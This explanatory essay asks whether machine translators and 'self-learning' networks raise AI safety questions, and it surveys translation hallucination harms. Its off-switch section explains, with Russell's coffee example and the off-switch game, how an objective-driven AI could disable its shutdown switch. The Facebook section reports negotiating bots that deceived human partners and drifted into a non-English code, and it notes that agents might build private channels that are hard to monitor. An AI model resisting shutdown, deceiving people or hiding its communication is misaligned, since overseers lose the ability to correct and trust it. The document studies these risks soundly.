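# Do machine translation and self-learning neural networks already raise AI safety questions, or is it too early?

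## What are these systems, and what kind of AI worries safety researchers?

Neural machine translation is automatic translation by a single neural network trained on sentences paired with their human translations. A neural network is a program built from many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs come close to the examples, so nobody has to write grammar rules. The method reached mass use in September 2016, when Google Translate began using it for Chinese-to-English translation. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) reports about 18 million translations a day in that direction.

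Google's older system cut a sentence into words and phrases and translated them more or less independently. The new one, a neural network, translated the sentence as a whole, and the results were good enough that people began to ask what else such networks might learn to do. Some saw translators and self-taught game programs as early forms of the AI that safety researchers fear, which people could no longer correct or stop. Others thought that a program which turns one sentence into another had no bearing on AI safety. Judging between these views requires some detail about what a translator computes and what exactly the researchers fear.

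### Inside Google's 2016 translator

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) published the full design in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. The program first splits text into wordpieces, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. In their example, a headline about jet makers, "makers" stays whole while "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". A vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces covers almost any text, because fragments can spell out words that never appeared in training. Both languages share one vocabulary, which makes it easier for the network to copy names and numbers directly into the translation.

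An encoder network then turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one per wordpiece. Each vector is a row of about a thousand numbers. The encoder has eight layers of long short-term memory, a type of network that processes a sequence piece by piece and keeps a running memory. Its lowest layer processes the sentence in both directions because the clue to a word's meaning may come after it. In "the bank of the river", for example, the vector for "bank" has to depend on "river", three words later.

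A second eight-layer network, the decoder, produces the translation one token (a wordpiece or the end-of-sentence symbol) at a time. A component called attention connects the encoder to the decoder. Before each new token, a small network scores how relevant each source position is at that step. The program exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It then uses these weights to average the encoder's vectors and passes the average to the decoder. Earlier neural translators had to carry the whole sentence in one internal state, and according to slides from a Google talk at the workshop IWSLT (2017), translation broke down on long sentences.

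At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the source sentence X and the tokens produced so far. The probability of a complete translation Y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of these:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

In an example with invented numbers, a network translating the German sentence "Es regnet" gives "It" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, "rains" 0.5 after "It", and the end symbol 0.9 after "It rains". The human translation, "It rains", then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Programmers prefer to add logarithms to avoid multiplying many small numbers, which here gives −0.51 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.31.

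Training raises that figure. The maximum-likelihood objective is the sum, over all sentence pairs in the training data, of the log probability that the network gives to the human translation Y*:

O(θ) = Σ log P(Y* | X; θ)

The symbol θ stands for all the weights together. If one round of adjustment lifts "rains" from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves the other two numbers alone, the probability of "It rains" climbs from 0.27 to 0.378 and its log from −1.31 to −0.97. For English to French, Wu and colleagues repeated such adjustments over 36 million sentence pairs, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors. Nothing in the objective refers to truth, or to what the reader will do with the translation. It measures only how probable the network makes the human's wording. (The team also tried a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs, but left it out of the experiments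 on Google's own data.)

When the program translates a new sentence, picking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely translation. Suppose that before the adjustment the network also gave "Rain" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, "falls" 0.9 after it, and the end symbol 0.95 after that. "Rain falls" then has a total probability of 0.342, higher than the 0.27 for "It rains", but a program that chose "It" at the first step would never find it. Beam search avoids this by carrying several partial translations forward, typically eight to twelve in Google's system. After the adjustment, the same search returns "It rains", with a probability of 0.378.

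Wu and colleagues corrected the raw probabilities in two ways. Each extra token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, which favours short outputs, so they divided the log probability by a term that grows with length. They also penalised candidates whose attention weights had skipped part of the source. Together, the two corrections raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on a French development set. BLEU is an automatic score based on the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

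Bilingual raters scored English-to-Spanish translations from 0 to 6, giving the finished network an average of 5.43, human translators 5.50 and the old phrase-based system 4.89. The test used single, fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. Le and Schuster acknowledged that the network still dropped words, mistranslated rare names and translated each sentence without using the surrounding paragraph as context.

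The abilities the system lacks matter as much for safety as its quality. Once the search settles on a finished sentence, the job ends. The next request starts from the same weights and carries nothing over, so no aim can persist between requests. The program outputs only text and cannot open a file or rent a computer, so it affects the world only when a person acts on its words. Its weights also stay fixed while people use it. Google trained the model, converted the weights to a compact form, and served that fixed copy on its own chips. Engineers could train a better version later, but that was a separate process run by people.

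Eric Drexler built a general argument on this example in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Drexler calls translation a "bounded, episodic" task and argues that it would remain one even if the translator had superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. Training for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge at the current sentence, and describing the system as an agent with plans for the future would serve little purpose. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates the idea with a superintelligent Google Translate that catches subtleties even native speakers miss. Drexler argues from the system's design and reports no experiment, and the argument depends on developers continuing to want only a translator.

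### Four things people call "self-learning"

The press has used "self-learning" to describe several quite different processes, and much of the alarm about machine translation, as well as some of the reassurance, comes from confusing them.

"Self-learning" usually means learning from examples. Google's translator learned this way. People chose the network, the data and the objective, and a program adjusted the weights.

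The word can also refer to transfer, where training on some tasks produces ability on another that nobody trained. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a single network that could translate between two languages without having been trained on paired examples of them, which is known as zero-shot translation. The result surprised people, but the new ability was still a form of translation, and the network's weights still didn't change during use.

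In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself, so it produces its own training data and needs no record of human play. People still supply the rules and the definition of winning.

The remaining sense, a system that improves its own design, worries safety researchers most. Forerunners existed by 2017. Drexler lists work in which reinforcement learning searched for better network architectures and training algorithms, though people still had to define the search space. He also distinguishes AI tools that speed up AI research across a whole field from a single agent that rewrites itself. He treats the tools as a natural consequence of AI progress and argues that they do not require such an agent.

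### The AI that safety researchers have in mind

Researchers do not agree on one definition of the danger. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no clear, common definition of loss of control in either. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) quotes a workable definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Four properties recur across such definitions and their accompanying lists of warning signs.

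Generality is the broadest of these properties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. Generality matters here because escaping human control would take many skills at once. A program would have to handle computers and people, and plan around both. A pure translator may have learned about these things in training, but it has no way to use that knowledge. The industry is also trying to build general systems. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic groups in the field, opens with the leading companies' stated goal of AI that can do anything a human can.

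Safety researchers also worry about agents, which in the current sense are AI systems that take many steps with tools to reach a goal. A bad translation has no effect until somebody relies on it, but an agent may delete a folder before anybody checks its work. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that dangerous scenarios would probably require a system to carry out complex plans over long periods.

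A system may also keep pursuing its objective when people try to stop it or change what it is doing. Most of the theory centres on this resistance to correction. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, confine their review to such systems, because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. The signs they look for include self-preservation, strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself to other machines.

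The last property is that the system helps improve itself. The European code lists self-improvement as a possible source of loss of control, along with AI that autonomously creates other AI. Bengio and colleagues worry that automated AI research could speed up the other dangers. People learn less about a new version of a system from tests on the previous one, and faster development leaves less time to repeat the tests.

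A system with only one of these properties poses little danger. A chess program pursues victory despite its opponent's resistance, but it is harmless because it can only move pieces. Bengio and colleagues add that, besides having the capabilities, a system would need a tendency to use them against human control, and people would have to deploy it with enough access for that tendency to cause harm.

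### Why an objective can make a system resist being switched off

A machine could resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued otherwise, and the best-known answer is in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell starts from what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. If a capable machine's objective is to fetch coffee and someone switches it off on the way, the coffee does not arrive. So any plan that disables the off switch scores higher on the objective than an otherwise equal plan that leaves the switch alone, and a machine that can find such plans will choose them. For the same reason, staying switched on is a subgoal of nearly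 every objective.

An objective can make this dangerous just by being incomplete, even if it isn't malicious. King Midas's wish was incomplete in this way: he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food did too. People then have good reason to switch the machine off, but its objective counts against letting them. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, similarly said in September 2026 that dangerous subgoals could arise without any bad actor.

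Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, turned the argument into mathematics. A robot has a plan whose value to a human is U. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the switch, shut itself down for a value of zero, or propose the plan and let the human decide. The advantage of letting the human decide is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

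Here E is the average over the robot's probabilities for U, and π(U) is the chance that the human lets the plan go ahead. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, they will approve the good plan and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 6. Δ is therefore 4, and the robot leaves the switch alone. If the robot is instead certain that the plan is worth +10, but the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, deferring is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. Δ is then −1, and the robot's best move is to disable the switch.

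Russell and his co-authors concluded that machines should be uncertain about their objectives and treat a human's attempt to switch them off as evidence about those objectives. Uncertainty doesn't fully solve the problem, though. If the human in the first example errs 40 per cent of the time, Δ falls to zero, and above that rate even the uncertain robot does better by ignoring the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, some uncertainty is necessary for the machine to preserve the off switch, but not that it is sufficient. Bypassing the human is also sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler should not offer the toddler an off switch.

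This theory describes idealised decision-makers and applies only to systems that choose actions by their expected effect on an objective. Google's translator has an objective in one sense, the sum of log probabilities above, but the training program used that sum to adjust the network. In use, the network compares candidate sentences. It does not compare the outcomes of staying on and being shut down, and it could not prevent a shutdown anyway. *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarises an October 2026 interview in which Russell made a similar distinction. He said that fixed objectives worked well in the laboratory, where a robot could do little except roll about and people could foresee most consequences, but that problems arise when the same approach drives systems with many more possible actions.

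### Harm from error or misuse, and loss of control

A machine translator can still do harm. If it translates "twice a day" as "twice an hour" on a medicine label, someone may overdose, and a fraudster can use an accurate translator to send the same scam in twenty languages. These harms come from error and misuse. They don't require the system to have general ability or aims, and people can investigate them as they would any faulty or abused product.

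Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues limit the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they distinguish these from the unintended behaviour that present systems already show. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says control could be lost either because systems actively undermine the controls on them or because people passively hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. Uuk and colleagues start from a broader definition, a developer's inability to reliably predict or steer a system, but study only the power-seeking form of the problem.

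A useful test for loss of control is whether people can still notice and fix a fault. An agent that wipes a company's database by mistake has done serious harm, but if engineers can halt it and restore the data, they haven't lost control of it. If it also switches off the monitoring that would have let them halt it, they are starting to lose control.

Misalignment means that a system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. It makes loss of control more likely, but the two are not the same. Uuk and colleagues note that a misaligned system may stay under control if its safeguards are good enough. Better training data and a human check on medical texts will reduce translation errors, but they would do very little about a system that hides what it is doing.

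Whether it is too early to worry therefore depends on the kind of harm. Error and misuse warrant concern as soon as people rely on a system, which they did with Google's translator from the day it launched. For loss of control, the answer depends on how close anyone is to building systems with the four properties and on how long safeguards will take to develop. The time needed for safeguards was the core of Russell's reply when the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars.

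## Did Google's translation network invent its own language?

In November 2016, two months after the launch, several news sites reported that Google's translator had invented its own language. Inquirer Technology's *Google's AI translation tool creates own secret language* (2016) appeared on 23 November, and Slashdot's *Google's AI Translation Tool Creates Its Own Secret Language* carried much the same story from TechCrunch. Davies (2016), in *Google AI translation tool starts to teach itself*, joked that the network had no evil intentions to hide, but wrote that it appeared to have created a language. A few months later, Morris (2017) repeated the claim on the World Economic Forum's website in *Google's AI translation tool seems to have invented its own language*.

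The story came from a blog post by three Google employees, *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Schuster, Johnson and Thorat, 2016). They wrote, more cautiously, that they saw "a sign of existence of an interlingua in the network". An interlingua is a representation of meaning that several languages share. Translation researchers had discussed the idea since at least the 1950s, but most practical systems handled one pair of languages at a time because a reliable system for many languages was too hard to build.

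### One extra token

Google had a practical reason to want a single network. With about 100 languages, a separate model for every direction would mean some 10,000 models, and translating everything through English would still take more than 200. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* describes how engineers trained one network on all the language pairs together, putting one artificial token in front of each source sentence to name the target language. For example, "Hello, how are you?", preceded by the token for Spanish, might be paired with "Hola, ¿cómo estás?". The engineers didn't mark the source language, since the words nearly always made it clear. They left the encoder, decoder and attention unchanged.

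In one test, a single network with 255 million weights handled twelve translation directions that had previously needed twelve networks with 3 billion weights in total. Its BLEU scores were on average 5.6 per cent lower than theirs.

For the zero-shot test, the engineers trained one network only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then had it translate Portuguese to Spanish, which they had expected not to work at all. The encoder had learned to process Portuguese and the decoder to produce Spanish, but never for the same sentence. The closer the encoder's vectors for a Portuguese sentence are to those for its English equivalent, the better the Spanish should be, because the decoder can process them as if the source were English. Zero-shot quality is therefore an indirect test of how similarly the network represents different languages.

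| Direction | Method | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese to Spanish | Neural network with direct training on this pair | 31.50 |
| Portuguese to Spanish | Neural networks, by way of English | 30.91 |
| Portuguese to Spanish | Older phrase-based system, by way of English | 28.99 |
| Portuguese to Spanish | Zero-shot, after training on four directions | 24.75 |
| Portuguese to Spanish | Zero-shot, after training on two directions | 21.62 |
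| Spanish to Japanese | Neural network, by way of English | 18.00 |
| Spanish to Japanese | Zero-shot | 9.14 |

Zero-shot translation worked, but even the older phrase-based system did better when it translated through English. Between unrelated languages such as Spanish and Japanese, the zero-shot score fell by half. Both languages must also have appeared somewhere in training, so the method cannot handle a new one.

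The gain from 21.62 to 24.75 is odd because the two extra directions, English to Portuguese and Spanish to English, were the reverse of what the task needs, and the network had no more weights than before. The Google team thought that only some form of interlingua could explain this. When they gave the four-direction network a little real Portuguese-Spanish data, about a tenth of what the directly trained network had used, its score rose to 31.77, so it must already have learned most of what it needed for the task.

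### Clusters of meaning, and a stray one

To look for the interlingua, the team took 74 sentences, each in English, Japanese and Korean. A network trained only on pairs that included English translated every version into the other two languages, producing 444 translations. At each step, the team recorded the context vector, the average that attention passes to the decoder. They then used t-SNE to reduce the 9,978 vectors to three dimensions while keeping close neighbours together.

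The points clustered by meaning. One cluster held the translations of a sentence about the altitude of the stratosphere, from all three source languages. Schuster and his co-authors inferred that the network encoded something about what sentences mean, since memorising matching phrases would not explain this grouping.

The results for the Portuguese–Spanish network were less clear. Many of its zero-shot translations formed a large cluster separate from the directions it had trained on, and these tended to have lower BLEU scores. The team measured how far the vectors of each zero-shot translation lay from those of the same sentence in a trained direction. The correlation between that distance and translation quality was −0.42, so distance accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in quality (0.42 squared). The network shared representations across languages only partly, and its translations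 tended to be worse where it did not share them. The team also examined only the positions of the vectors and did not alter them to see what the decoder would do.

They did alter the target-language token. In place of the token for Japanese or Korean they fed in a blend of the two,

(1 − w) × Japanese + w × Korean,

and raised w from 0 to 1. One might expect a hybrid language halfway, but most of the time the output simply switched from one language to the other at around w = 0.5. In one example it was Japanese at 0.56, a jumble of both at 0.58 and Korean, with unnatural word order, at 0.60. A blend of Russian and Belarusian passed through Ukrainian on the way. The team's explanation is that the decoder has learned which words follow which in each language, and that its first few words largely settle the language of the rest.

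### What the popular story got wrong

The context vectors are not a language in the ordinary sense. The encoder and attention compute them, the decoder uses them immediately, and no two systems exchange messages in them. They were not secret either, since Google's engineers recorded thousands of them and published the picture. People find such vectors hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to check what a network is doing, but that applies to neural networks in general.

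In a popular article on the programming site freeCodeCamp, Gil Fewster added that Google Translate could now "learn from the people who used it". Its weights were fixed during use, so it could not learn from users. Fewster later put a disclaimer at the top of the article, in which he admitted to some anthropomorphising and reported that experts considered the advance incremental.

The story is partly right, because nobody programmed the network to represent meaning in a shared way across languages. But its designers chose to use the same weights for every language, and a network built that way will usually fit the training data better if it reuses computations across languages than if it keeps the languages separate.

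### Facebook's negotiating bots

A similar story about Facebook chatbots broke in 2017, and the experiment behind it has more to do with AI safety. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built bots that bargained over a handful of books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own point values for the items, which added up to 10 and were hidden from the other bot. Both scored zero if they failed to agree. The team first trained the bots to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then applied reinforcement learning with points as the reward.

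When the team updated both bots in this second stage, the bots' messages drifted away from human language. The reward counted only the items won, so the bots gained nothing by using English if another string got the right reaction from the partner. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the bot would take three items and leave the rest. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training. They kept one bot fixed, and after every four rounds of reinforcement learning they added a round of imitating human dialogues. The Telegraph reported instead that Facebook had shut the robots down. Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017) reports that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers,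 called the coverage irresponsible.

The bots also learned to deceive in plain English. In one dialogue, the books were worth nothing to the bot and the two hats five points each. It opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it presented giving up the books as a compromise, kept the hats and scored 10 out of 10. The people in the training data were mostly honest, so a bot that only imitated them would seldom try this. But this bot generated several candidate messages, simulated how the conversation might go after each one, and sent the message with the highest expected score. This method selects a feint if it has the highest expected score, whether or not anyone intended deception.

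It was not an especially good negotiator. It averaged 4.6 points against people, who averaged 4.2, but only 57 per cent of its negotiations ended in a deal because people walked away from its stubborn demands. The plain imitator reached a deal 77 per cent of the time and averaged 4.7 points.

Facebook's bots could gain from leaving English or bluffing because they were trained to obtain a result, whereas Google's translator was trained to match human wording. Kahn reports that agents trained with much more reinforcement learning might develop private ways of communicating if they had to cooperate, and that people would struggle to monitor them. Kahn is less worried about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that caused alarm in early 2026 when some agents posted about wanting encrypted channels. Those agents were probably echoing science fiction and human forum posts, and people may have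 prompted or faked some of the messages.

### Shared features in large language models

Researchers have since asked whether large language models use an interlingua. These models learn from general text in many languages and can translate, though that is not their only purpose. Researchers also have better tools than Google's team had in 2016, because they can change a network's internal state and observe the effect on its output.

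In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They broke its activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. In all three cases, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. This is much stronger evidence than a plot of clusters. However, the inserted features had to be six times their natural strength, and the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team has tried.

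Grammar works in a similar way. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) examined number, gender and tense in two open models. Removing only the features shared by many languages reduced detection of these properties to near chance across languages.

Some evidence suggests that such models partly rely on translating into English internally. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied internal states from successful runs of a 34-layer model into failing ones. A default towards English appeared at layers 15 and 16, the content became transferable at layer 17, and the choice among other target languages settled around layer 24. But English cannot be the whole explanation. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a model on French, German,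 Arabic and Chinese alone, and its middle layers still shared features across languages. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) cautions that one common method, decoding words from a model's middle layers, assumes that the model's final decoding step is also valid at those layers, which may not be true.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested the idea from the outside. If a model translates through a shared representation, its score from a source language S to a target language T should depend on how good it is at each language separately:

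BLEU(S→T) ≈ a × skill(S) + b × skill(T) + c

With skill measured by a multiple-choice knowledge test, this equation explained 73.9 per cent of the variation in the BLEU scores of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Adding the product of the two skills to the equation raised that only to 74.1 per cent. The product is a crude measure of whatever is special about a pair such as Spanish and Portuguese, but a second check also found little effect specific to a pair, since the average scores of each source and target language explained 93 per cent of the variation.

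Other results rule out a clean interlingua. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that Hindi written in Latin letters activated an almost entirely different set of language-associated units from Hindi in its own script. They had selected those units for responding to particular languages, so the result is weaker evidence about the units that languages share. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found in a small Llama model that at least 98 per cent of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences had vectors closest to the average for their own language, even in the middle layer. The languages may still share a good deal there, since a vector can carry both meaning and language, but the middle layer still retains information about which language a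 sentence is in.

### General ability without an aim

Google's network applied what it had learned only to new pairings of languages it already handled. In a large language model, Brinton and colleagues found that the components that matter most for correct translation also strongly affect whether the model writes grammatically in a single language. Training on broad data seems to produce parts that serve many tasks, so it is risky to assume that a system can do only the task its developers had in mind.

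Finding an interlingua in a network is almost no evidence about the network's aims. A feature for "large" would be just as useful in a dictionary program as in an agent planning a burglary. To identify an aim, one would have to see a system favour some outcomes over others and change its behaviour to reach them. Facebook's bots did this inside their tiny game, and people could notice it without finding an interlingua in them. What the training rewarded and how the program chose its next message explained the behaviour.

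## What harm has machine translation already done?

The recorded harm comes from translation errors, and the most dangerous errors are often the ones that read well. Neural systems usually write more fluently than the statistical systems they replaced, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) warns that this makes it easier for them to misinform people. Output that the source text does not support is usually called hallucination, and it is often perfectly fluent.

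### Why the failures are fluent

The decoder's probabilities at each step add up to 1, so some token always comes first, however little the source sentence has contributed. Nearly all the target sentences in the training data were normal human writing, so when the source X gives the network nothing to go on, its predictions fall back on what usually comes next in such writing:

P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X) ≈ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

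The right-hand side no longer contains X, so the program is only continuing its own text, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word. Beam search doesn't help, because it returns the best candidate it has found even if every candidate is very improbable.

A mild form of this happens in ordinary sentences. Turkish has no separate words for "he" and "she", but English usually needs one or the other. A 2018 essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes how Google Translate defaulted to "he" for doctors and soldiers and "she" for nurses and teachers.

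In 2018, Motherboard reported that users were getting extreme mistranslations from Google Translate by typing nonsense. The word "dog", typed 19 times and translated from Maori into English, produced a warning about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. Repetitions of "ag", treated as Somali, gave phrases about the "sons of Gershon". Alexander Rush, a translation researcher then at Harvard, explained that the network learns to produce something resembling human language "at all costs", so strange input yields fluent but unrelated text. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies suggested that the religious tone came from the Bible, one of the few long texts translated into nearly every language. Google would not say whether it trained on religious texts.

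The outputs also changed abruptly. In Language Log's *Electric sheep*, a 2017 post on a linguistics blog, repeating a two-character Thai sequence 18 to 24 times gave "This is how it is supposed to be", but a 25th repetition changed the output. Its author thought that a filter for very unlikely input would stop most of the strange outputs, but that it would be unwise to assume normal-looking sentences were safe.

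*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) measured how much each source word influenced the output. During hallucinations, a few source words accounted for most of the influence, and the pattern barely changed as the translation went on. In a good translation, one would expect the influence to move through the sentence.

### How often translators hallucinate

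Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched for hallucinations in translations of ordinary text. They trained a standard German-to-English network on two thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate the rest, about 1.3 million sentences after cleaning. They then used several automatic detectors to pick out 3,415 suspicious translations for professional translators to label.

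Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had ordinary errors and 294 were hallucinations. Some hallucinations were just repetition, but 208 were fluent sentences with little or no connection to the source. A complaint in German that bus and subway tickets in Stockholm were too expensive became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station," which someone who couldn't read German would have no reason to doubt.

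The 294 cases make up 9 per cent of the sample, but Guerreiro and colleagues had deliberately chosen translations that looked bad. Earlier researchers had reported hallucination rates between 0.2 and 2 per cent, and the team expected its own rate to be near the bottom of that range. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the 18 million Chinese-to-English translations that Google produced each day in 2016 would have included 36,000 hallucinations.

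The best practical detector was the network's own confidence, the average log probability per token:

(1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, X)

L is the number of tokens. "It rains", with its log probability of −1.31 over three tokens, scores −0.44. A sentence whose tokens each had a probability of 0.1 would score −2.30 and would be suspect. This average worked as well as a detector that had access to the human translation. A popular tool for estimating translation quality caught fewer than half as many hallucinations as the simple confidence measures. Guerreiro and colleagues also generated alternatives for each flagged translation and kept the best. This raised the share of correct translations among the flagged ones from 33 to 85 per cent and cut the hallucination rate to about a third.

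Many translation products now use large language models, which fail somewhat differently from older networks. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes these failures at Language Weaver, a commercial translation business. Made-up content from the older networks was often repeated words or babble, which was easy to spot. Language models are more likely to add a plausible phrase. In one case, an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named no country, but the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. The company's own quality checker missed some of these additions. A second detector looked for runs of words with no counterpart in the source, but it ignored single added words because flagging them would have caused too many false alarms.

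Vasileva and Sim collected examples to test detectors and did not estimate a rate. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) provides an estimate for one small language, Sylheti, which is related to Bangla and spoken in Bangladesh and north-eastern India. The study examined five language models translating between the two languages. Human reviewers checked 200 sentences in each direction and found hallucinated or inconsistent content in roughly 13 to 17 per cent of outputs, depending on the prompt.

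In the newest broad measurement, *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Bansal, Lewis and colleagues tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on sentences about Covid-19 in 36 languages, with the latest round in May and June 2026. They called a system usable if it reached 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, a similar score that also counts shared sequences of letters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google Translate scored 75 and 74 on chrF++ from English into Latin American Spanish, but 21 and 25, respectively, into Dinka, a language of South Sudan.

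Of the African languages tested, only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic had usable translation both to and from English. Bansal and colleagues took very low scores from the language models as a sign of hallucination. But the scores measure overlap with a human translation, so they can't be used to count dangerous errors. That requires someone to read the translations with their use in mind.

### An arrest over a greeting

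On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook, standing beside a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. The caption was an Arabic morning greeting. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to Magid's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017). The bulldozer made the mistranslation more believable because attackers had used such vehicles before. The police discovered the mistake while questioning the man and released him after several hours. They confirmed that they had arrested him by mistake, but the account of how the translation led to the arrest comes from the newspaper Haaretz. The police would neither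 confirm nor deny that account, according to Inquirer's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

Facebook had announced its move to neural translation that August, according to IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post*, but the company did not explain this error. Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) tried to work out how it happened. The caption seems to have been a colloquial blessing, roughly "may He give them a good morning", and changing one letter would turn the verb into "slaughter". Other readers proposed different misreadings. Several thought the form belonged to spoken dialect, in which case it may have been rare in the software's training data.

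Besides the network's error, the arrest required officers to act on the translation without asking anyone who knew Arabic. It made sense, and a picture seemed to support it.

### Translated medical instructions

Hospitals provide the best evidence on dangerous errors, because researchers can compare machine and human translations of the same text. For *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families going home. Professional translators and Microsoft's neural translator each translated them into four languages. Other professionals then graded the results in 148 short sections, without knowing which translations were the machine's. They called an error clinically impactful if it was likely to delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

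| Language | Sections with such an error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions with such an error, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the software did about as well as the professionals, and the difference for whole instructions could easily be due to chance. In Somali, almost every section had a serious error. The examples include a feeding tube that became a "test tube" and an asthma plan that left out the sentence about taking rescue medication. The professionals also made many mistakes, so it would be unfair to compare the software with a perfect human translator.

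*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found the same divide between languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers each explained 20 translated instructions. Google Translate preserved the meaning in 94 per cent of cases in Spanish and 82 per cent in Chinese, but only 68 per cent in Farsi and 55 per cent in Armenian. The Armenian figure is rough because it comes from only two volunteers. In one Armenian instruction for treating pain, Google Translate rendered "ibuprofen" as "anti-tank missile". Taira and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which professional translators judged 2 per cent of Spanish instructions and 8 per cent of Chinese ones potentially harmful.

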